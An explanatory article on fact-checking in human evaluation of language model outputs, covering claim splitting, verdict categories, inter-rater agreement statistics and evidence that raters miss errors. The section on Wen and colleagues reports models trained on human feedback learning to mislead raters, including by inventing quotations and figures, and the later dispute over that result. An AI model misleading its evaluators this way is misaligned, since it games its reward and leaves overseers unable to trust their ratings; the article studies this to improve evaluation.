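# Fact-checking and accuracy penalties in human evaluation of language model outputs

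## Fact-checking in human evaluation and the terms it uses

Human evaluation means having people judge what a language model writes. Developers use the judgements to compare models and to train new ones. A *rater* judges whole answers, either by scoring them or by choosing between two answers to the same question. A *checker* takes the statements in an answer one at a time and looks up evidence to decide whether each is right. The same person often does both jobs in one sitting, which makes it easy to mistake a rating for a check.

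### One answer, rated and checked

Suppose someone asks a model whether school gardens change what children eat, and gets this reply, in which every name and number is invented:

> Yes. A 2019 trial in 40 Danish schools found that pupils who tended a garden ate more vegetables a year later. Karen Holm, who led the trial, called the result "a quiet revolution in the lunchbox". Today 62% of Danish primary schools have a garden.

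A rater who sees a short, direct answer that mentions a study, a scientist and a figure might give it four out of five, and would probably prefer it to a vaguer answer. The rater can make both judgments without opening another page to check it.

A checker first extracts the *claims*, which are statements that can be true or false and that someone can check separately. Counted coarsely, this answer has three. For the quotation, the checker finds a newspaper interview in which Holm uses exactly those words. The trial report contradicts another claim: the gardening pupils could name more vegetables and were more willing to taste them, but they ate no more than the other pupils. For the 62%, the checker finds a survey of one region but nothing for the country. The interview, the report and the survey are the *evidence*, and the decision on each claim is a *verdict*. The answer's *factual precision*,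 the share of checked claims that the evidence supports, is one third. The false claim is especially serious because the answer's "Yes" depends on it. Evaluators must decide how large an *accuracy penalty*, meaning a deduction from the score or a cap on it, to apply.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators rate real chatbot answers to medical questions as a whole on a three-point scale, then check each answer for errors section by section. Reviewers settled many of the disputed sections. The correlation between an answer's average overall rating and its share of sections with an error was −0.39. Answers with more errors tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation is too weak for an overall rating to replace a section-by-section check.

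Checking claims one by one began before language models, in newsrooms and at sites such as PolitiFact, where journalists publish verdicts on politicians' statements and explain their reasons. Researchers borrowed those verdicts as data, 106 claims in 2014 and about 12,800 in 2017, but the journalists had written their reasons for people, not programs. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, used Wikipedia instead. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from its pages, then checked each claim without seeing the sentence it came from. From 2021, researchers applied the same kind of check to models' own answers, because models had begun to cite sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to browse the web and collect passages, and had people mark how well those passages supported each claim before choosing the better of two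 answers. The marking was usually optional, and only the final choice was used in training. The vocabulary from that period is still in use, although the models are obsolete.

### True, or supported by a source

A checker who finds a page that supports a claim has shown that the claim has a source, but not that it is true.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear test of support: a source *P* supports a sentence *s* if an ordinary listener would accept "According to *P*, *s*". In one example, the sentence says that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source gives his birth date, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The sentence passes, even though the listener has to work out the age by subtraction. If the source had given the wrong birth year, a sentence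 with the resulting wrong age would also have passed. Rashkin and colleagues accept this, since they avoid judging factuality and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

The share of answers that raters judge supported by a source can be much higher than the share they judge true. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built a model that attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer, and asked raters whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. Raters marked this answer plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, 59.3% of the model's answers passed on both counts. When raters judged the same answers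 without the quotations, next to a list of known right and wrong answers, only 22.2% passed as truthful and informative. The gap should be smaller on ordinary questions. A true claim can also lack support. Menick and colleagues point out that a short passage is unlikely to support the true claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher".

Evaluators check whether a claim is supported, rather than whether it is true, mostly because raters can judge support. Nakano and colleagues had raters compare claims with passages because this is easier and leads to more agreement than independent research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. They also note that training a model on these judgments rewards it for picking references that raters will find convincing, even where the rest of the evidence points elsewhere. That drawback seems acceptable for many evaluations, provided the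 evaluator says which sources count. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) does this by defining factual precision as support by a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia, rather than as agreement with a single global truth.

The *reference time* is the date as of which a checker judges a claim true or false. Leaving it open gives odd results. In one comparison, Nakano and colleagues told raters to accept any claim that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden all counted as correct answers to a question about the current US president. This rule was lenient toward the old Reddit posts that the model's answers were compared with, but it would be far too lenient for a model expected to answer as of today's date.

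### Three verdicts

Checkers mostly use the three verdicts of Thorne and colleagues: *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information*. Two examples from the dataset show the difference between the last two, which people new to the work tend to treat as one. For the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", the evidence is a sentence saying that Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian island. An island cannot be in both places, so the sentence refutes the claim. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", the evidence is a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer. A person can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to answer "not enough information" unless they found something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

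The claim about 62% of Danish schools belongs here too. Marking it as false penalizes the model for an error that nobody has shown, but accepting it would also let through invented statistics, since a search finds nothing about those either. These claims therefore need a separate category, and whoever runs the evaluation has to decide in advance how it affects the score. Min and colleagues combine it with refuted claims under the label "not supported", which is simpler but doesn't distinguish a gap in Wikipedia from an error by the model.

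The verdict also depends on how long the checker looked. In the FEVER guidelines, "not enough information" was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle, but annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. The label must therefore cover both claims that Wikipedia could not settle and claims that annotators ran out of time to check.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

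Checkers make mistakes in two directions. The *miss rate* is the share of false claims that a checker passes as true. The *false alarm rate* is the share of true claims that a checker marks as false. Here is an invented checker who has judged 200 claims, of which 20 are really false:

| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Checker marks it false | 12 | 9 |
| Checker passes it as true | 8 | 171 |
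| Total | 20 | 180 |

The checker misses 8 of the 20 false claims, a miss rate of 40%, and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 true claims, a false alarm rate of 5%. Overall, the checker is right on 183 of 200 claims, or 91.5%, but a person who passed every claim unread would be right on 90%. When most claims are true, a single accuracy figure can hide a high miss rate.

Because this set has nine times as many true claims as false ones, even a low false alarm rate means that many of the claims marked false are true. The checker marked 21 claims as false, and 9 of them are true, so more than two in five of the "errors" reported to the model's developer are not errors. The table has no cell for verdicts of "not enough information", so an evaluator should count them separately.

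Someone also has to know which claims are false. That knowledge usually comes from *adjudication*, a second review that settles claims on which earlier judgements differ. Adjudication therefore misses any claim that everyone judged wrongly in the same way.

### Agreement, and what rare errors do to it

Many evaluators give the same claims to two people and report how often their verdicts match, without establishing whether the claims are true. Percentage agreement is simple to compute but easy to misread, because two people who rarely mark anything as false will agree on most claims even if they haven't read them.

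Cohen's kappa is the usual way to correct the agreement between two people for chance. It is (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*), where *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* is the agreement expected if each person gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) shows how kappa behaves on several sets of 100 yes-or-no judgements. The first two rows below use counts from that paper, with the judgements read here as passing or flagging a claim. The third row is invented to continue the series.

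| Both pass | Only one flags | Both flag | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| 84 | 15 | 1 | 85% | 84% | 0.04 |

In the middle row, one checker passes 90 claims and the other 85. If they judged at random at those rates, both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the claims and both would flag 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, for 78% agreement by chance. They actually agreed on 85%, which is 7 of the 22 possible points above chance, so kappa is 7/22, or 0.32. In the bottom row, chance alone would give 84%, which leaves almost no agreement beyond chance. Shankar and Bangdiwala also give a case with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05, in which each person flags five claims but they never flag the same one.

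Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea but suits more situations, including any number of checkers, missing data and graded scales. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha calculates chance from all the checkers' verdicts pooled together, whereas kappa uses how often each checker gives each verdict. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, think this matters a good deal, since kappa can be higher when two checkers differ in how often they give each verdict. In the middle row above, both coefficients are 0.32 to two decimal places.

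In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of medical annotators agreed 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15. In 10,859 pairs of judgements neither annotator saw an error, in 313 both did, and in 2,045 they differed. About 10% of all labels were therefore "error", and random labels in that proportion would disagree 18.2% of the time. The annotators disagreed 15.5% of the time, so alpha was 1 − 15.5/18.2, or 0.15. When one annotator marked an error, the other had marked one in the same section 23% of the time.

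Statisticians disagree about whether to trust a low kappa when raw agreement is high. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) treats the low figure as a defect of kappa. In its example, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.04. The paper recommends Gwet's AC1, whose correction for chance agreement stays small when one label dominates, and which gave 0.88. But one evaluator had found four community trials, another six and the third none, so all three never agreed that a trial was a community trial. A kappa near zero describes that result fairly well. On Cecil and Freedman's counts, AC1 is about 0.81, which would look reassuring to a reader who did not know about the 23%. Fact-checkers are looking for the rare label, so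 a coefficient that plays it down is a poor choice as the only one.

Critics of kappa have a point about comparisons, because the coefficient depends on how many claims are false. Suppose two checkers each have a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If half of the claims are false, their kappa is 0.81, but if 2% are false, the same checkers get 0.25. A low kappa is therefore not evidence of poor checking unless the share of flagged claims is also known. The medical annotators flagged about 10% of claims, and two checkers with 5% error rates who flagged that share would score around 0.45. The rarity of false claims therefore explains part of the gap between the annotators' 0.15 and a perfect 1, and the rest comes from annotators marking different things.

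Odd values of this sort still appear regularly. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 alongside exact agreement of 78.6%, and *Exposía* (2026) attributes negative alphas to a few penalty marks that did not overlap. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, which is better than reporting any one alone. Printing the counts, as Cecil and Freedman did, is better still, because readers can calculate all of these coefficients and the 23% from them.

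## What raters miss when they do not check facts

Checking claims takes time and money, so when planning an evaluation it helps to know first how many errors raters would notice without it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came close to measuring this. The researchers showed people a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. For trivia questions, they told people not to look anything up. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the participants' ratings were higher for the right one about 59% of the time on trivia and 59% to 60% of the time on multiple-choice exam questions. Guessing would give 50%.

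That is only slightly better than guessing. The models are now outdated (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), and 37% to 50% of their answers were wrong because the sample included many questions on which the models had low confidence. But Steyvers and colleagues were measuring how well people judge answers, and better-written answers are unlikely to have made that easier.

### Three minutes with the evidence at hand

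Raters in real evaluations can often do some checking, but they have little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people under these conditions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training models on people's preferences. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the language model then learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which were which.

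In the reading task, 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, saw a long passage, a question and two possible answers. The model had picked one answer and argued for it. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions. Wen and colleagues had dropped people who did badly in a trial round, so these raters were probably better than most.

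Wen and colleagues identified wrong outputs using gold labels, which are reference answers they treated as correct. The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset, where three to five people had settled each answer with no time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem in the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem.

The table gives the share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. It is the miss rate for whole answers instead of single claims.

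| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human verdicts on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading | Predicted votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

For the programming row, Wen and colleagues used two easy tests in place of direct human preferences, because raters in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program.

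Raters approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more outputs after training, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Anyone who compared the models by approval would have reported an improvement that hadn't happened. In the first reading setup, raters were wrong on 58.5% of all outputs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The trained model often invented quotations and figures to back its choice, and one rater accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. Some raters ran three to five tests of their own on a wrong program, and it passed them all.

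The time limit matters because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or perhaps 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read. The raters used their full three minutes, which is enough time to look for a relevant paragraph but not to read the whole passage, as the people who produced the gold labels could. Wen and colleagues did not test the same raters without a limit, so it is unclear how many of the misses more time would have prevented. Three minutes is still longer than is usual in the field, where, as they point out, a rater may spend about one.

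### The dispute over the result

Later work has disputed the training half of this study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the reading passages short, so in 86% to 88% of the examples the model lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

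They then repeated one of the two reading setups with whole passages and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on more than the cuts. They did not repeat the human study. They found milder cuts in the programming setup, and on the forum LessWrong they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a person with no time to read it.

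The critics have the stronger argument. Wen and colleagues also found that a model rewarded for real correctness misled raters much less, which suggests that the reward was the problem. Their study is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary preference training makes models misleading, but it is still good evidence about raters, because their misses do not depend on how the model came to write convincing falsehoods. Even before any of the disputed training, raters who could see the passage accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers as correct. These cases were hard because each wrong option was the one that had tempted most people in the original dataset. Raters would probably catch more of the errors in everyday answers.

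### Tone, length and citations

Experiments on style suggest that raters miss a larger share of errors from some models than from others. Their scores may therefore rank the models wrongly, whereas missing the same share from every model would leave the order roughly right.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers, who are people doing small paid tasks online, then marked the outputs for several kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues carefully marked a smaller set themselves. The models are long out of date, but the design is still one of the clearest available. The figures are the share of outputs marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

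| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The versions rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, while Hosking and colleagues found the most there. The right-hand column is probably based on about 60 outputs per row, so its exact order is uncertain, but the columns differ by too much for the sample size to explain.

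The instructions asked the crowdworkers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. Most of them can't have looked up much. Asking raters to check facts achieves little unless their pay and schedule give them time to do it.

Even errors that raters notice may have little effect on overall quality scores. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues compared marked errors with overall quality scores from a separate group of people. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

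Length has a similar effect. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answers to 40 general questions, some with deliberate mistakes, and corrected any version that did not follow the plan. The major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The researchers had 377 crowdworkers compare the versions in pairs, then converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

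| Version | Crowdworkers | More qualified raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

A lead of 55 points means that crowdworkers would prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one about 58% of the time. They also rated the long answer about level with a correct answer in poor English. The last column comes from 20 people with master's degrees, who spent about two minutes on each comparison and ranked the version with major errors last of these four. Careful people can evidently catch blatant mistakes in that time. Wu and Aji also had crowdworkers judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, but this made no real difference. Short correct answers scored 963 on accuracy, and short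 answers with major errors scored 955.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Citations are the newest problem of this sort, because models that search the web attach them to most answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who asked their own question and saw two models answer it. It estimated how strongly features of an answer were associated with winning the vote. For about 800 conversations, a language model also labelled whether each cited page supported its claim. Voters favoured supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations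 may have had other qualities that voters liked.

A randomised experiment makes that explanation less likely. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in each reply. Replies had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Random links raised trust compared with no links, but by less than relevant links did. Five citations raised trust no more than one, which doesn't fit well with Miroyan and colleagues' finding that voters favour answers with more citations. Participants inspected a citation in 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any, and they could see a link's address by hovering the mouse over its number. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the study's evaluators also took the number of references as a sign of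 quality, whether or not the sources were credible.

Raters who do not check facts will tend to favour a model that writes confidently, at length and with many links. Some of these habits are useful, but they do not make the model's claims true.

### How often current models get facts wrong

The errors that raters miss still matter because new models continue to make them. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as of 22 October 2026. Here, a hallucination is a statement that the source document does not support. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is below that range at 5.6%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

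The rates come from a leaderboard that the company Vectara maintains. Each model summarises articles from Vectara's private collection, and its rate is the share of summaries in which the scorer finds something the article does not support. A summary with one invented date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. The rate measures whether the articles support the summaries, not whether the summaries are true.

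According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara has tracked these rates since 2023 with HHEM, its own detection model. The same paper introduces FaithJudge, a scorer that uses a language model and human-annotated examples. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 at 11.94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65%, which reverses their order on the October leaderboard, though the tasks differ as well as the scorer. False alarms add to the uncertainty, since a scorer that wrongly flags one good summary in twenty would give a perfect model a rate of 5%.

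The rates are thus a rough guide, but they suggest that errors are common enough to affect a comparison, even when the model is given the source. Professionals also miss such errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database of 2,292 court cases, as of November 2026, that involve fabricated or suspect material from AI. In one case, a law firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of which were fictitious. The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contained no such errors.

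Suppose one model makes an unsupported statement in 6.5% of its answers and another does so in 19.2%. If raters catch every error, an evaluator needs about 105 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If raters catch only one error in ten, roughly the rate for the crowdworkers on assertive outputs, the observed error rates fall to 0.65% and 1.92%. The evaluator then needs about 1,230 answers from each model. If raters also catch a smaller share of the more assertive model's errors, collecting more ratings won't correct the result.

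### When an unchecked rating is enough

Raters don't need to check facts when a false claim could not change the result, or when they can see for themselves whether the answer is right. The first condition covers tone, clarity, formatting, fiction and whether the model refused a reasonable request. Raters are fairly consistent about some of these. In Hosking and colleagues' study, agreement (Gwet's AC1) was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors, the lowest for any error type.

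The second condition applies to tasks with a known answer, as long as the raters have that answer and it covers everything they are scoring. An answer key for a mathematics problem covers the final number but not a historical aside in the explanation. For a program, the equivalent of an answer key is a full set of tests, since incorrect programs passed the few tests the students wrote.

Fact-checking is necessary when answers contain names, dates, figures, quotations or findings that raters do not already know, and someone will use the scores to choose a model, train one or describe one as accurate. It is most urgent when the models differ in tone, length or number of citations. Adding an "accuracy" scale to the rating form does not replace checking, as Wu and Aji's study of crowdworkers showed.

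When it is unclear whether an evaluation needs fact-checking, a small trial can settle the question. Raters score 60 answers from each model in the usual way, and checkers then check the same answers in full. If the checkers find no errors in a model's 60 answers, its true share of answers with errors is probably below 5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after zero errors in *n* answers is about 3/*n*. This assumes that the checkers miss nothing, which is optimistic. If they find errors, the evaluator can count how many the raters had already noticed. The full evaluation needs fact-checking unless the raters noticed most of the errors and did about equally well on every model.

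## Splitting an answer into claims and choosing which to check

To check an answer in full, a checker needs a list of its claims. Most evaluators now make that list using methods based on FActScore, by Min and colleagues, who asked three models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of claims for each biography, and people corrected the drafts. Other people then checked each claim against English Wikipedia, the only source they could use. The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words, depending on the model, and contained 26 to 41 claims, about one for every four words.

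Min and colleagues split the text so finely because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on such a sentence would be wrong about part of it.

An answer's factual precision is *s* / *n*, where *s* is the number of supported claims and *n* is the total number of claims. A model's FActScore is its average precision over all the prompts it answered, so every answer counts equally, however long it is. If one answer has 4 of 5 claims supported and another has 45 of 45, the score is 90%, although 98% of the claims are supported.

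The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. Medical advice checked against the open web would fit them badly.

The original scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search engine Perplexity. They are now only of historical interest, but they show how much a score can depend on how irrelevant claims are counted. Checkers could mark a claim "irrelevant", and the guidelines treat such claims as ones to remove. However, the published scores can be reproduced only if irrelevant claims stay in the total, *n*, and count as failures. Without them, Perplexity would have scored about 85%.

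The score also depends on which models split the answer and check the claims. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rescored an existing set of biographies using different models for both steps. GPT-4 got 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the two original automatic versions. The ranking of the ten models that wrote the biographies hardly changed, so such a score is useful for ranking models under one set-up but means little alone.

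### From sentences to claims

Later researchers kept the basic method but found many faults in the lists of claims. Suppose someone asks whether free buses reduced car traffic in Norhaven, an invented town, and a model replies:

> Yes, and other towns should envy the result. After Norhaven made its buses free in 2021, car traffic fell by 12% on days when parking charges applied, and the mayor, Ida Brandt, extended the scheme because of it.

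The checker first removes anything that can't be checked, such as the opinion that other towns should envy Norhaven. The "Yes" has to stay, because it answers the user's question by claiming that free buses reduced car traffic. It is easy to delete by mistake with the rest of its sentence.

Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, offer a workable test, which counts a statement as checkable if it is specific enough for a checker to know what evidence to look for. By this test, "MIT is one of the best universities according to the QS ranking" is much more checkable than "MIT is a good university". Opinions can also contain checkable claims. In "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID", the claim to check is "hydroxychloroquine cures COVID".

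People need practice to apply such a test consistently. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three people labelled sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers and found a factual claim in 63% of them. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. Automatic splitters differ even more. VeriScore found claims in only 68% of the sentences that people had marked as containing a factual claim, while DnD found claims in 97% of those marked as containing none.

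The next step is to split what remains into single claims. If a claim still has several parts, a checker may accept the whole claim on evidence for only one part, an error that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in its own system. But splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become one claim per state, and eventually "California exists". The instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) include a sensible rule, which is to split a conjunction only when its parts could get different verdicts.

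A careless split of the Norhaven answer might look like this:

- Norhaven made its buses free.
- Norhaven made its buses free in 2021.
- Car traffic fell by 12%.
- The mayor is Ida Brandt.
- She extended the scheme.

The claim about traffic no longer matches the answer, which gave the 12% fall only for days with parking charges. If traffic over the whole year fell by 2%, a checker will refute a claim that the answer does not contain.

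This fault is common. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four people examined 451 claims from an older splitter and found 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of those had lost a condition. One read "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", without the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), by contrast, only 13 of 410 claims could not be understood on their own. The 410 claims came from biographies and texts on science and geography, and Liu and colleagues note that splitters work well on simply structured texts such as biographies. An evaluator should therefore test a splitter on the kind of answers it will have to split.

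To repair the list, the checker restores the lost condition and replaces "she" and "the scheme" with what they refer to. Deciding how much context to add is harder. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. If John Smith supports government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a checker may refute it after finding that he opposes regulating AI. A claim about "the court" that stopped the Florida recount in Bush's favour needs no more context, since only one court fits that description.

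The claim splitter Claimify puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a checker can see which words are guesses. If readers would disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify labels it "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops all of it, including any clear parts. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. A model that writes vaguely could escape checking this way, so the evaluator should report how many sentences were dropped for this reason.

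In a test that used GPT-4o throughout, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, compared with 89% for DnD, a rival splitter. Claimify was only slightly better at keeping the context a claim needs. When GPT-4o judged each claim with and without its full context, using separate Google searches, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of those from three rivals. Some verdicts may have changed only because the searches returned different results.

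Finally, the checker drops duplicates, including any claim that another one implies. It drops "Norhaven made its buses free" because the version with the date implies it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that, without this step, a biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect factual precision. Models they trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored over 80%. Their filter removes implied claims and gives little weight to those that would be true of almost anyone.

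Here is the finished list for Norhaven, with invented evidence:

| Claim | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Free buses reduced car traffic in Norhaven. | The town's traffic report attributes the whole fall to parking charges. | Refuted |
| Norhaven made its buses free in 2021. | The council minutes record it. | Supported |
| After that, car traffic in Norhaven fell by 12% on days when parking charges applied. | The traffic report gives this figure. | Supported |
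| Ida Brandt is the mayor of Norhaven. | The town's website lists her. | Supported |
| Brandt extended the free bus scheme. | A local newspaper reports it. | Supported |
| Brandt extended it because car traffic had fallen. | Her letter to the council gives passenger numbers as the only reason. | Refuted |

Factual precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The careless list would have given 4 out of 5, or 80%. Its one refuted claim was not in the answer, and it left out both of the answer's errors.

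### True claims that make a false answer

The last claim in the table is easy to miss because it links two true facts. Liu and colleagues found that the older splitter lost an average of 1.24 such causal or temporal links per answer. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give an extreme example, the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. A checker who sees only the two separate facts will mark both as true.

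Checking each claim separately can miss errors in answers that mix up people with the same name. A Llama model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of an American football coach. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

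Chiang and Lee's remedy is to group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, find the Wikipedia page that fits the group best, and check the whole group against that page alone. They had three people check 300 biographies in both ways:

| Model | Each claim checked separately | Claims grouped by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
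| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama does better than Tulu in one column and worse in the other. The models are old, and each name belonged to several people, so the gaps should be much smaller on ordinary questions. Still, the same thing can happen with companies, laws or drug trials that have similar names. A simple safeguard is for the checker to reread the whole answer after giving the verdicts and add any claim missing from the list that a reader would take from the answer.

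### Which claims to check

Teams often can't afford to check thirty claims per answer; Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check each biography. Checking every claim makes sense when answers are short or any error could do harm. It is also the only way to find out whether a particular answer is free of errors.

A random sample of claims gives a fair estimate of factual precision over many answers, as long as a program picks the claims, because checkers who choose for themselves will probably favour the easy ones. But a sample reveals little about any single answer, because a checker who looks at 5 randomly chosen claims out of 20 will miss the most important one three times out of four.

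The third option is to check what matters most. Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has, an example from Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. One answer says nine and adds ten correct facts about the planets. Another says eight but gets two of its ten extra facts wrong. The table shows their factual precision when the number of planets counts the same as any other claim, twice as much, or ten times as much:

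| Answer | Counts the same | Counts double | Counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine", ten of ten extra facts right | 91% | 83% | 50% |
| "Eight", eight of ten extra facts right | 82% | 83% | 90% |

With equal weights, the answer that is useless to the person who asked scores higher. The ranking depends on the weights, and Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set them.

Asking people for one verdict on the whole text may not solve this. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared people's verdicts on whole summaries with five language models' verdicts on each sentence. Under a strict rule, one false sentence fails the whole summary. On two of four datasets, people's verdicts were closer to an average of the sentence verdicts than to the strict rule, whichever model judged the sentences. On the other two, people's verdicts were closer to the average for three of the five models.

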